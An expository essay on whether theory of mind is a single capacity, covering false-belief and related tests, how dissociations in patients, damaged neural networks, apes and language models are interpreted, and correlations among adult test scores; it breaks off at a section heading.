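# Theory-of-mind dissociations in AI systems, animals and humans, and whether the human faculty is a single capacity

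## What theory of mind is, and what it would mean for it to be one capacity

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, knowledge and desires, and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Some researchers prefer the terms "mindreading" or "folk psychology", which differ slightly in focus but mean much the same thing (Bambini and Lecce, 2025, *At the heart of human communication*).

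The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They meant that an individual "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict what others will do.

The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with years of laboratory training. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor struggling to get bananas. In one tape the bananas hung overhead, in another they lay outside the cage, and in the other two a box stood in the way, once with heavy cement blocks in it. The trainer held each tape on its last five seconds and gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. The trainer then left the room to avoid giving the answer away. Sarah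 chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah attributed to the actor both a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They also considered two simpler explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. Or she might have attributed only the purpose and then picked what she herself would have done, which they described as "a theory of mind restricted to purpose". A further test counted against this second explanation, because her choices depended on who the actor was. She chose the picture of a good outcome eight times out of eight when the actor was her favourite trainer, but only twice in eight when he was a man she showed no affection for. This is still not evidence that she attributed knowledge.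 Premack and Woodruff looked for such evidence by showing her an adult and a four-year-old facing the same six tasks, to see whether she would expect the child to fail more often. She chose the correct solution five times out of six for each of them, and the experimenters then recalled that children of about that age can do all six tasks. The study that gave the field its name therefore left open whether an animal could attribute purposes without attributing knowledge or belief.

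### The false-belief task

Several philosophers who commented on the chimpanzee paper, including Daniel Dennett, pointed to a more general difficulty. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates it with a simple case. Some chocolate is in a basket, and one animal expects another, which is looking for food, to go to the basket. The first animal may attribute to the second a belief about where the chocolate is, or it may know where the chocolate is and expect hungry animals to go where the food is. Both explanations lead to the same prediction, so we cannot tell from a correct prediction which explanation is right.

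The remedy is a story in which somebody believes something false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first such test for children in 1983, and *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it into what became the standard version. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

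The right answer is the basket. To reach it, a child has to take account of two of Sally's mental states, as Leslie (2000) notes: her desire for the marble, without which she would not look anywhere, and her belief about where it is. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer "the basket" by reasoning either that Sally will look where she thinks the marble is or that she will look where it really is. Once Anne moves the marble, the second line of reasoning leads to "the box" instead. A false-belief task is any test built this way, so that the right answer follows from a character's false belief rather than from the facts.

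The true-belief story is still useful as a control. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gave people and AI systems a version in which the second character moves a different object and the important one stays where it was. A respondent who merely names the last place mentioned in the story gets both versions wrong, so one who gets only the false-belief version wrong is more likely to have trouble reasoning about the belief.

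Children typically begin to pass the test in the preschool years. Younger children consistently say that Sally will look where the marble really is. Bloom and German warn against reading too much into this failure, because the test has heavy task demands, meaning things it requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. The child must follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both places, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. Passing is therefore more informative than failing. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) argues that even passing depends on an unspoken agreement about how stories work. In Wimmer and Perner's original version, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in one cupboard and his mother moves it to another. Strictly speaking, Maxi might know where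 his mother likes to keep food and look there first. Most people over four or five ignore this possibility because nothing in the story suggests it.

### Other tests

Some tasks require only a judgment about whether another person knows something. Bloom and German describe a study by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched an attractive toy being put on a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent. When the children later wanted help getting it down, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been absent. They needed to work out only that the parent had missed something, not what false belief the parent held.

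Higher-order belief tasks ask about mental states nested inside one another, such as Anne thinking that Sally wants her to believe something. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, used questions with up to seven levels, counting the participant's own point of view as the first. Adults find these questions hard. Premack and Woodruff put the most that humans can handle comfortably at about four levels.

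Some tests use remarks that differ from what the speaker means or knows. In the Strange Stories, a character says something that is not literally true and the participant has to explain why. *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives an example in which a mother cooks her daughter's favourite meal, the daughter goes on watching television without thanking her, and the mother says, "That's what I call politeness!" Irony tests use only this kind of remark, and the participant must see that the speaker means roughly the opposite and is mocking someone. In the hinting task, the remark is an indirect request. For example, a friend standing near a closed window says that it is a bit hot, and the participant must say what the friend wants done.

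The faux pas test uses stories in which someone says something hurtful by accident. In one story that Strachan and colleagues used, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa arrives, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The participant has to understand that Jill would feel hurt and that Lisa did not know the curtains were new. Scoring in their study depends on the question about what Lisa knew.

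The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test uses photographs instead of a story. Participants see the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words best fits what the person is thinking or feeling. *A Study of Theory of Mind in Paranoid Schizophrenia* describes a version with 36 photographs. The test's designers hold that it measures recognition of a mental state without its content. A participant can see that a man looks suspicious without knowing what he suspects, whereas passing the Sally story requires knowing what Sally believes.

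### Five senses of "a single capacity"

Strachan and colleagues call theory of mind "far from being a unitary construct" and describe it as an interconnected set of notions. Montgomery and colleagues also describe a network of interconnected concepts, but conclude that theory of mind is unitary in this respect. The two groups mean different things by "unitary". In general terms, a single capacity is an ability whose tasks all depend on one shared component, but that component could be any of several different things.

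Theory of mind could be a body of knowledge. A person who understands the Sally story knows that seeing something leads to beliefs about it, that beliefs and desires together lead to action, and that someone who looks in the wrong place will be surprised and disappointed. The same knowledge helps with Lisa and the curtains. Philosophers use the name "theory-theory" for the view that people understand one another by means of such a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, Morton introduced the name in 1980, partly as a reminder that the view is itself a theory and might be wrong. Test results may not show whether someone has this knowledge. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) argues that a creature could keep track of others' beliefs, within limits, without representing them as beliefs, and could pass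 many false-belief tasks in this way. Two individuals with the same score might then not share the concept of belief.

A stronger claim is that theory-of-mind abilities share one mechanism, a mental process that takes in what a person sees and does and infers what that person thinks or wants. Leslie (1994) is a leading defender of a mechanism dedicated to this task, often called a module. *Unique Theory of Mind Differentiation in Children with Autism and Asperger Syndrome* summarises an account in which the module infers one's own mental states as well as other people's. Simulation theory, by contrast, treats reasoning about oneself and reasoning about others as two distinct abilities. People may also have no special mechanism and rely instead on language, memory and self-control. *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II* (Dowker and Frye, 2025) reports that researchers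 still disagree about this. Their dispute is about cognitive architecture, meaning the component processes in a mind or machine and the connections between them.

Psychologists who work with test scores usually have something else in mind, a single statistical factor. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would account for the fact, if it is a fact, that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In the simplest model each person has some amount *F* of the factor, and

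score on a test = loading × *F* + remainder,

where the loading is a number that states how closely the test follows the factor, and the remainder is peculiar to that test. With scores on a standard scale and unrelated remainders, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so that loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 give a correlation of 0.42. If there is one factor with high loadings everywhere, all the tests correlate well. Whether they do is an empirical matter, and *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory* collects many studies in which they do not.

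Neuroscientists who call theory of mind one capacity may mean that it has one brain network. Wellman reports that adults have a distinctive network for theory of mind, which is not apparent in infants and emerges over childhood. This network could be one mechanism spread over several regions, or several mechanisms that sit in neighbouring regions and usually work together, so finding it does not settle how many mechanisms it contains.

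In the remaining, developmental sense, theory of mind would be one capacity if its abilities all arrived at the same point in childhood. Taken literally, this seems to be false. Wellman describes a sequence in which North American and European preschoolers come to understand, in this order, that people can want different things, believe different things, be ignorant of something, believe something false, and hide an emotion. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand ignorance before differences of belief, and this variation in order is hard to reconcile with the abilities all arriving at once.

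Theory of mind could still be a single capacity in some sense even though children acquire its parts at different ages. They could be learning one connected body of knowledge a piece at a time, as they do with arithmetic.

In adults too, though less obviously, theory of mind could be one body of knowledge without being one statistical factor. Apperly and colleagues observe that from middle childhood onwards people tend to pass tests for the key concepts, yet still differ in how well they understand others. Suppose every adult has the same concept of belief and every test on the list requires it. The tests might still show no correlation, because something everyone has in equal measure cannot explain why one person scores higher than another. Similarly, all chess players know the rules and need them to play both openings and endgames, but knowing the rules does not make those who are good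 at openings good at endgames.

Conversely, if all the tests are long written stories, good readers will do better on all of them, and a single factor will appear in the scores even if the tasks share nothing specific to mental states.

This matters for interpreting a dissociation, in which the same individual or system succeeds on one task and fails on another. In a double dissociation, a second individual or system shows the opposite pattern. A two-year-old who adjusts to a parent's ignorance but fails the Sally story shows a dissociation. The child may fail because understanding false belief and understanding ignorance depend on different mechanisms, or because the story is too long and wordy for a two-year-old, but the scores alone don't establish either explanation.

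Unlike children, apes and language models do not grow into adults with the ordinary human faculty. A language model, or large language model in full, is a neural network (a program with many adjustable numerical connections) that engineers train to predict text. They usually train it further to follow instructions, which is why it can answer a typed question about Sally. Apes and language models both pass some tests of theory of mind and fail others that people are thought to pass together. If an ape or a language model has one of these abilities without another, does that show that the two are separate in humans?

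## How a dissociation is supposed to reveal separate parts of a mind

Psychologists first drew conclusions of this kind from people with brain injuries. Cognitive neuropsychology, a field that emerged in the 1960s, studies what such patients can and cannot do in order to learn how the healthy mind is organised. *Double Dissociation* describes one of the field's early successes, which concerned memory. Most theorists of the time thought that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory. The case of a patient known as HM was consistent with this theory. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. On this theory, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something else, which HM had lost.

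Another patient, KF, had the opposite problem. A severe head injury had damaged his left parietal lobe, and when given two digits he could recall only the first. Yet his ability to learn new material, such as pairs of words, was normal. If everything in long-term memory had to come through short-term memory, his learning should have been impaired too. When Elizabeth Warrington first told Tim Shallice about KF, Shallice replied that it was theoretically impossible. They later published the case together, and it moved opinion towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

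This reasoning depends on assumptions that Alfonso Caramazza did much to spell out in the 1980s. The mind must have parts that can fail separately. An injury may weaken or remove parts but must not add new ones, so that whatever the patient can still do comes from what is left of the original system. Healthy people must all share one architecture, or studying a patient would teach us only about that patient. Caramazza also argued for studying patients one at a time, because two people with the same diagnosis may have different damage, and the average of their scores may describe neither.

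### One resource and two tasks

A single dissociation may appear only because one task is harder than the other. Suppose that tasks A and B draw on the same mental resource, and that A needs 30 units of it and B needs 60. A healthy person with 100 units passes both. A patient left with 45 units passes A and fails B, even though the two tasks rely on the same resource and the patient just has less of it. Shallice called this a resource artefact. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which nobody would take as evidence of a separate part of the mind for reading rare words.

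Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955 as better evidence. In the example, no patient could pass B and fail A for lack of the resource, because anyone with the 60 units B needs also has the 30 A needs. If such a patient turns up, the tasks must differ in more than how much of this resource they need. The natural suggestion is that each task depends on its own part, and that the two patients have damage to different parts.

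Shallice noticed that a good deal hangs on how we define the reverse pattern. Real patients get scores, not just passes and failures, and scores on two tasks can fall at different rates as a resource runs down. Suppose that A holds up well under mild damage and then collapses, while B declines steadily:

| Resource left | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 95 | 70 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 |

The patient with 70 units of the resource does better on A than on B, and the patient with 20 units does better on B than on A. A single resource has produced what looks like a double dissociation, and the patient with 70 units outscores the other on both tasks. Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients with each other on each task. For a double dissociation, one patient must do better on A and worse on B than the other. A single resource cannot produce that pattern if having more of it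 never lowers a score.

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria cites two real patients with reading disorders who meet this standard. CAV could read more abstract words than PW (55% versus 13%) but fewer concrete words (36% versus 67%).

### Tasks that share almost everything

Chater shows in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that a case like this doesn't establish that the two tasks depend on different systems. If the mechanisms for A and B overlap almost completely, but each task also needs one tiny component of its own, damage to either component will abolish one task and leave the other untouched. The double dissociation can therefore be complete even though the tasks share nearly everything. Chater compares this to allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. Someone who knew nothing of anatomy might wrongly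 infer that the body digests the two foods in separate systems.

The allergies are consistent with part of the original inference, because there is something specific to each food. But they undermine the step from "each task needs something of its own" to "the tasks are separate". This matters for theory of mind, which could be a single capacity even if two tests of it doubly dissociate, because the tests could share one component while each also needs something else.

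In Chater's second example, neither task has its own component. One athlete gets blisters from throwing the javelin and another from putting the shot. Each can still manage the other event, because both events use the whole hand but put pressure on different parts of it. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, makes the same point with an imaginary system that names shapes. Two components take part in naming every shape, but one handles rectangles more easily and the other handles ovals more easily. Slight damage leaves the system unable to name either ovals or rectangles, depending on which component is damaged. An investigator would be right to infer two components but wrong to infer one for each shape.

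Chater points out that a double dissociation can arise even if healthy people use exactly the same parts of the body, to the same degree, for two tasks. People normally stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it, while someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. This double dissociation depends only on which substitutes are available after the injury.

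Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, systematically damaged a simple electrical system and concluded that even when a system does have separate parts, double dissociations will typically not reveal what they are.

### Damaged networks

Researchers can repeatedly damage the same artificial neural network and then look inside it, which they could never do with patients. The networks in these studies are tiny by present standards, with a few layers of connected units.

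In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) reproduced the contrast between CAV and PW in a network that learned to read 40 words through their meanings. For every word, one set of connections produced a rough version of the meaning and a second set refined it. When Plaut removed 20% of the first set, the network lost many abstract words and kept most of its concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the second set, it did worse on concrete words than on abstract ones. The network represented concrete words with more features, so training built stronger connections for them in the second set, and abstract words depended more on the first.

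This shows that the patients need not have separate components for concrete and abstract words. But the two sets of connections did different jobs, so it doesn't show that a double dissociation can come from a system with no internal divisions. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call the two sets modules, and says he would rather avoid the word.

A more uniform network provides a harder test. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with only 16 units in its middle layer to copy strings of eight binary digits, except that it had to reverse the last three digits if the first four were all the same. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. Removing one middle unit led to error rates of 0.9% on the rule and 50% on the exceptions. Removing a different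 unit led to error rates of 50% on the rule and 25% on the exceptions. A neuropsychologist who saw only these scores might well have concluded that the network had one part for the rule and another for the exceptions.

Bullinaria and Chater doubted that the result would survive in larger networks, because a single unit can have a large effect in such a small one. As they suspected, the double dissociations became single ones in later work with more units, and the exceptions were always lost more easily. Bullinaria reports that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of middle units before these artifacts of small size disappear. These results support the traditional inference fairly well for networks that spread processing evenly over many units.

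Bullinaria later found a way around this by presenting the irregular items about 30 times as often as the regular ones. Training makes an item robust if it follows a rule or comes up often, so each kind of item now had one of these advantages. Light damage removed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones, and by combining different kinds and degrees of damage he obtained a full double dissociation. This took careful balancing, but a similar balance may exist in real languages, where irregular words tend to die out or become regular unless people use them often.

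### Double dissociations by chance

In all of these cases, the researchers could identify something that the two kinds of damage did differently. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, used only one kind of damage. They trained a network to produce the plurals of 2,280 English nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs, with regular and irregular words all going through the same 200 middle units. They then made 1,065 damaged copies of one trained network, removing a random 3% of the connections from each.

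The damaged copies' scores varied widely, although the damage was equally severe each time. Their scores on regular verbs, measured against the undamaged network, formed a lopsided bell curve, with most copies moderately impaired and a few much better or worse. Their scores on irregular nouns formed another. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, so some copies kept their regular verbs and lost their irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett describe these double dissociations as the tails of a distribution. They compare the damaged copies to patients who come through an emergency ward, most of whom show nothing of theoretical interest, while journals publish the ones who do.

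In 2006, Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow tested how often chance produces a clean dissociation by making 13,720 random lesions to a similar network, each removing 1% of the connections. Davies reports their strictest count, in which a damaged copy counted only if it kept at least 95% of its normal performance on one class of words and at most 50% on another. By this standard, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one did the opposite.

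Davies estimates that two randomly drawn copies of this network have about a 1.3 in a million chance of showing opposite patterns, and so forming a double dissociation. Someone who tested just two patients and found a split this clean would have good reason not to attribute it to luck. But someone who searched all 13,720 copies could find 126 such pairs, all of them including the same unusual copy. The network therefore shows that one striking pair of cases is not enough by itself, but it gives no reason to dismiss a double dissociation that turns up regularly in both directions.

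### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, had already argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They proposed a stricter pattern, the reversed association. According to Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, it requires two findings: between some conditions the scores on both tasks rise together, and between others one score rises while the other falls. The conditions can be different patients, different groups, or the same people tested in different circumstances. Here is an example with three:

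| Condition | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 50 |
| Y | 60 | 70 |
| Z | 80 | 60 |

Both scores go up by 20 from X to Y. The score on A goes up by another 20 from Y to Z, but the score on B goes down by 10.

Suppose that a single variable, such as memory or attention, determines all six scores, and that its effect on each task is monotonic, which means that increasing it always moves the score in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. It may raise scores on one task and lower them on the other, and the size of its effects may vary. Since the scores on A are 40, 60 and 80 in conditions X, Y and Z, the variable's value in Y must lie between its values in X and Z. The score on B in Y would then have to lie between 50 and 60, but it is 70, so no single variable of this kind can explain the scores.

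Conditions Y and Z alone would not have been enough, even though A goes up and B goes down between them. A single variable could do that by helping with A and hurting B, without any separate abilities. For instance, a child might have a habit of naming the place where the marble started. The stronger the habit, the better the child will do on the Sally story and the worse on a version in which Sally watches Anne move the marble. Condition X rules out explanations like this because both scores improve from X to Y.

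Researchers can apply the test with state-trace analysis, in which they plot scores on one task against scores on the other and check whether all the points could lie on one line that only rises or only falls. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes used this method to re-analyse databases of experiments on reasoning and category learning, and *State-trace analysis* (2020) reports that many dissociations that had seemed to support distinct processes were consistent with a single underlying variable.

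The test's weak point is its assumption that effects are monotonic. Kadlec and van Rooij show that without this assumption, a single process can also produce a reversed association. A network built by Christopher Kello and colleagues, and described by Davies, may be an example. They trained it with one setting, the input gain, at a middle value. With the gain turned down, the network did better on new items than on exceptions, and with the gain turned up, the reverse was true. A setting that works best at a middle value does not have a monotonic effect, so we should not expect the test to work on it.

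Nor does a reversed association show that the processes behind it are independent, although Dunn and Kirsner thought it did. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample with two processes, *p* and *q*, both of which improve the score on task A:

score on A = *p* + *q*, where *q* = −*p*².

The second process depends entirely on the first, and the score on A is *p* − *p*², which rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on B rises with *p*, the two scores will improve together at first and then move in opposite directions, even though nobody could change one process without changing the other.

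The test also measures how many things varied, which may differ from the number of mechanisms. In some pairs of Juola and Plunkett's damaged copies, one copy is better on both kinds of word, and in other pairs each copy is better on one kind. Together these pairs form a reversed association, even though the network has a single route. Random damage can alter such a network in thousands of ways, so it's not surprising that one variable fails to describe the results.

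### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that no pattern of scores proves that a mind has separate parts, but he thinks neuropsychologists never needed such proof. Scientific evidence generally doesn't entail the theory that explains it. Nobody expects reaction times to prove a theory, for example. A double dissociation likewise supports separate components when they explain it better than the alternatives do. On this view, the networks were useful to neuropsychology because they added to the list of alternatives.

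Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how this works:

odds after the finding = likelihood ratio × odds before the finding.

The odds compare a two-system theory with a one-system theory. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if there are two systems, divided by its probability if there is only one. Davies imagines a simplified brain with two locations and supposes that a single system would produce a double dissociation in a given pair of patients with probability 0.001. If there are two systems and both are spread over the whole brain, the probability is still 0.001. If each system has its own location, the probability is 0.1 when the patients' injuries are in different places and zero when they are in the same place, which averages 0.05. Treating these two arrangements of the systems as equally likely gives an overall probability of 0.0255, so a double dissociation multiplies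 the odds in favor of two systems by 25.5. If scans show that the injuries are in different places, the factor rises to 50.5.

The figures are invented, but they show that strong evidence can leave a question unsettled. If other evidence had already made the one-system theory a hundred times as probable as its rival, it would still be about four times as probable after the double dissociation.

This account also explains why HM and KF had different effects. HM's dissociation did little to change anyone's mind because the prevailing theory could explain it. KF's was also a single dissociation, but it seriously damaged the theory, which implied that a patient like KF should not exist. Chater agrees that even one dissociation can be powerful if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it, and Bullinaria and Chater give double dissociations the same standing as other experimental data. The two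 sides' views are fairly close, despite the titles of their papers.

The difficulty is in finding the probabilities. To say how strongly a split favours separate components, we need some idea of how often one system would produce it anyway, and that depends on what each task requires. Glymour shows that even very simple architectures become impossible to tell apart unless we know which tasks make the heaviest demands on each component. Before a split can count for much, researchers need to rule out at least four other explanations:

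- One task may be harder than the other. Unless somebody passes the harder task and fails the easier one, the patient with 45 units remains a perfectly good explanation.
- The tasks may differ in how much language, memory or self-control they require. A control story of the same length and structure, but without any beliefs in it, can help to detect this.
- The gap may be noise. Someone who scores just inside the normal range on one task and just outside it on the other may have nearly equal scores, which is why John Crawford and colleagues proposed that the difference between the two should itself be statistically significant.
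- Somebody may have picked out the case because it was striking. To judge this, readers need to know how many individuals the researchers tested and how many showed the split in each direction.

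## Whether theory-of-mind abilities go together in people

Most adults pass all the simpler tests of theory of mind, so it is notable when an ape or a language model passes one and fails another. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024) reviewed 273 studies with about 47,640 adults. Average scores were about 88% of the maximum on a basic false-belief task, 87% on the Strange Stories and 86% on the faux pas test. The abilities go together in the sense that a typical adult has all of them.

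The adults who do best on one theory-of-mind test are not reliably the best on others. Psychologists say that these tests have mostly poor convergent validity, meaning that scores on different tests of the same supposed ability are mostly only weakly correlated.

### Correlations between adults' scores

Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a range of theory-of-mind tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. Scores varied widely on every test, so there were differences to compare, but doing well on one test did not predict doing well on another in any of the three age groups. Montgomery and colleagues report that the adults' correlations ran from −0.115 to 0.125. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two tests have in common, so no two tests shared more than 1.6%.

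Montgomery and colleagues suspected that the choice of tests partly explained this, since Warnell and Redcay had aimed for variety and were not testing a particular theory. Montgomery and colleagues used a theory from François Quesque and Yves Rossetti, who had argued that only some of the popular tests require people to represent a point of view that conflicts with their own. The Strange Stories and false-belief tasks require this, but the Eyes test may require only that people recognise expressions. The Frith-Happé animations may not require it either. In these, participants watch a large and a small triangle move as if, for example, one were coaxing the other out of a room, and then describe what happened. On this theory, scores on the Strange Stories and on higher-order belief questions should correlate with each other but not with scores on the Eyes test or the animations.

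The participants were 207 students with an average age of 19. The strongest correlation was indeed between the Strange Stories and higher-order belief, at 0.27, and it barely changed (0.26) when the researchers controlled for age, social background, vocabulary and executive function (self-control, mental flexibility and working memory). The Eyes test did not correlate with any of the other tests. But the animations, which should have followed the same pattern as the Eyes test, correlated at 0.18 with the Strange Stories and 0.19 with higher-order belief. The students also rated their own ability to see things from other people's point of view, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the tests, at 0.16 at most.

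Yeung and colleagues found 75 measures in the literature and 93 reported correlations between them. Of these correlations, 63 were at least 0.19, which is about the median for research on individual differences. This count may make the tests look more closely related than they are, because where a study reported several correlations for the same two tests, the reviewers counted the largest. Correlations for the same pair of tests also sometimes varied widely between studies. For the Eyes test and the Imposing Memory Test, which is the test of higher-order belief that Montgomery and colleagues used, they ranged from −0.07 to 0.42.

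An average over many samples is more informative than a count of this kind. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, report an average correlation of 0.089 across 27 samples (99.9% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.178) between the Strange Stories and the Eyes test, two of the most popular measures in the field. They also list studies in which the Eyes test did not correlate significantly with the faux pas test, the hinting task, the animations and false-belief tasks. These non-significant results are weaker evidence than the average, because a small study can easily miss a modest correlation, but several of the studies had around a hundred participants.

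### Unreliable tests and ceiling effects

The obvious reply is that the tests are bad. If a test score is partly luck, it cannot correlate strongly with anything, however closely the abilities themselves are related. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from this kind of noise, and researchers usually estimate it from how well the test's own items agree with one another. Noise weakens a correlation according to the attenuation formula:

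observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

Suppose two abilities have a true correlation of 0.5, and the tests for them have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The observed correlation would be about 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.27, so a substantial relationship would look weak.

These reliabilities are realistic. In the study by Montgomery and colleagues, they were 0.69 for higher-order belief, 0.64 for the animations, 0.48 for the Strange Stories and only 0.31 for the Eyes test, which they gave in a short version with ten photographs. Even if the Strange Stories and the Eyes test measured exactly the same ability, scores this noisy could not be expected to correlate above 0.39. Dividing each observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true one:

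| Pair of tests | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories and higher-order belief | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Animations and Strange Stories | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Animations and higher-order belief | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Eyes and higher-order belief | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Eyes and Strange Stories | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Eyes and animations | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The correction noticeably raises the correlation in the top row, to 0.47. That is a moderate correlation, and it is reasonable to think that the two tests share something important. The correlations in the bottom three rows stay low. They are also the least certain, because the correction divides them by a small number, which magnifies any error in the original correlation.

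The average correlation of 0.089 is harder to attribute to unreliable tests. Yeung and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.68 for both the Strange Stories and the Eyes test, and correcting for this raises the correlation only to 0.13. With the much lower reliabilities that Montgomery and colleagues found, it would be 0.23. So unless the tests are far less reliable than anyone has reported, people who are good at explaining why a character said something untrue are only slightly more likely than others to be good at judging mental states from people's eyes.

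Yeung and colleagues applied the same correction for unreliability to 27 correlations among the eight most widely used tests. The number that reached 0.19 rose from 18 to 21. They conclude that unreliability cannot fully explain why some of the tests are weakly correlated. Their count understates the effect of the correction, because it leaves out increases in correlations that had already reached 0.19. For instance, the correlations between the Eyes test and a test based on picture stories rose from 0.43–0.54 to 0.65–0.81.

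Ceiling effects are a separate problem. If nearly everybody gets full marks on a test, their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with scores on a second test. In an extreme case, reported in *A multidimensional normative framework for fine-grained social cognition assessment with the BCS*, all 129 adults got the maximum of two points for detecting a faux pas. *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence* reports that adults' scores on a set of stories correlated with a picture-story test at only 0.08 when the questions were about what someone believes, but at 0.37 when they were about what someone believes that someone else believes. The first kind of question was easier and had produced a ceiling effect. Yeung and colleagues found average scores above 85% for about half of the measures that had the relevant data. Only about a third of the 75 measures were designed to detect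 differences between individuals, while most were meant to distinguish groups, such as patients from healthy people.

A correlation might also be too high. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults* reports a correlation of 0.42 between the Eyes test and the Strange Stories in a sample of 89, much higher than the average. But 35 of the participants were children, who did worse than the adults on the Eyes test and somewhat worse on the stories, and mixing ages makes any two abilities that improve with age appear related. The Eyes test also correlated at 0.35 with the control stories, which are about physical events and require no insight into anyone's mind. Most of the 0.42 may therefore have little to do with theory of mind.

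### Theory of mind and general intelligence

Besides using control stories, researchers can find out whether two tests share something specific to mental states by also giving people intelligence tests. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, did this with 203 American adults, who completed nine tests online. Three measured theory of mind: the Eyes test, a set of stories in which participants have to spot remarks that could upset someone, and the director task. In the director task, a figure behind a set of shelves asks for an object, such as the small cup. The participant can see a smaller cup in a compartment that is closed at the back, and has to ignore it because the director cannot see it. People were right on 59% of trials like this, compared with 94% of trials with no misleading object.

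Three more tests measured vocabulary and general knowledge. The remaining three measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. One of these was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of an abstract pattern.

| Test of theory of mind | Correlations with the other two | Correlation with Raven's |
|---|---|---|
| Director task | 0.17 and 0.18 | 0.32 |
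| Eyes test | 0.17 and 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Upsetting remarks | 0.18 and 0.24 | 0.33 |

Each of the three theory-of-mind tests correlated more strongly with Raven's matrices, a puzzle about abstract patterns, than with either of the other two. Unreliability does not explain this, because noise in the Eyes test should also weaken its correlation with Raven's. After correction for unreliability, the theory-of-mind tests correlate at 0.25 to 0.33 with one another and at 0.43 to 0.54 with Raven's.

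Navarro then compared several models of the scores. A model with a single factor for all nine tests fitted badly. A model with separate factors for theory of mind, fluid intelligence and knowledge at first produced correlations above 1 between the factors, which is impossible and usually means that something is wrong with the model. After Navarro allowed the Eyes test to depend on fluid intelligence too, this model fitted about as well as one that combined the theory-of-mind and fluid intelligence tests into a single factor. Navarro concludes that theory of mind is not one ability and that it is not just intelligence under another name. The evidence for the first conclusion is much better, because the scores give little reason to believe in a separate theory-of-mind factor when a model without one fits about as well.

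Effort might also explain some of the link with Raven's. The tests took about 90 minutes, and anyone who lost interest halfway through would have done worse on the remaining ones. Montgomery and colleagues, who tested students in person, found mostly negligible correlations between theory of mind and executive function. Vocabulary correlated more strongly with theory of mind, at 0.22 for the Strange Stories and 0.25 for higher-order belief.

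### How many factors?

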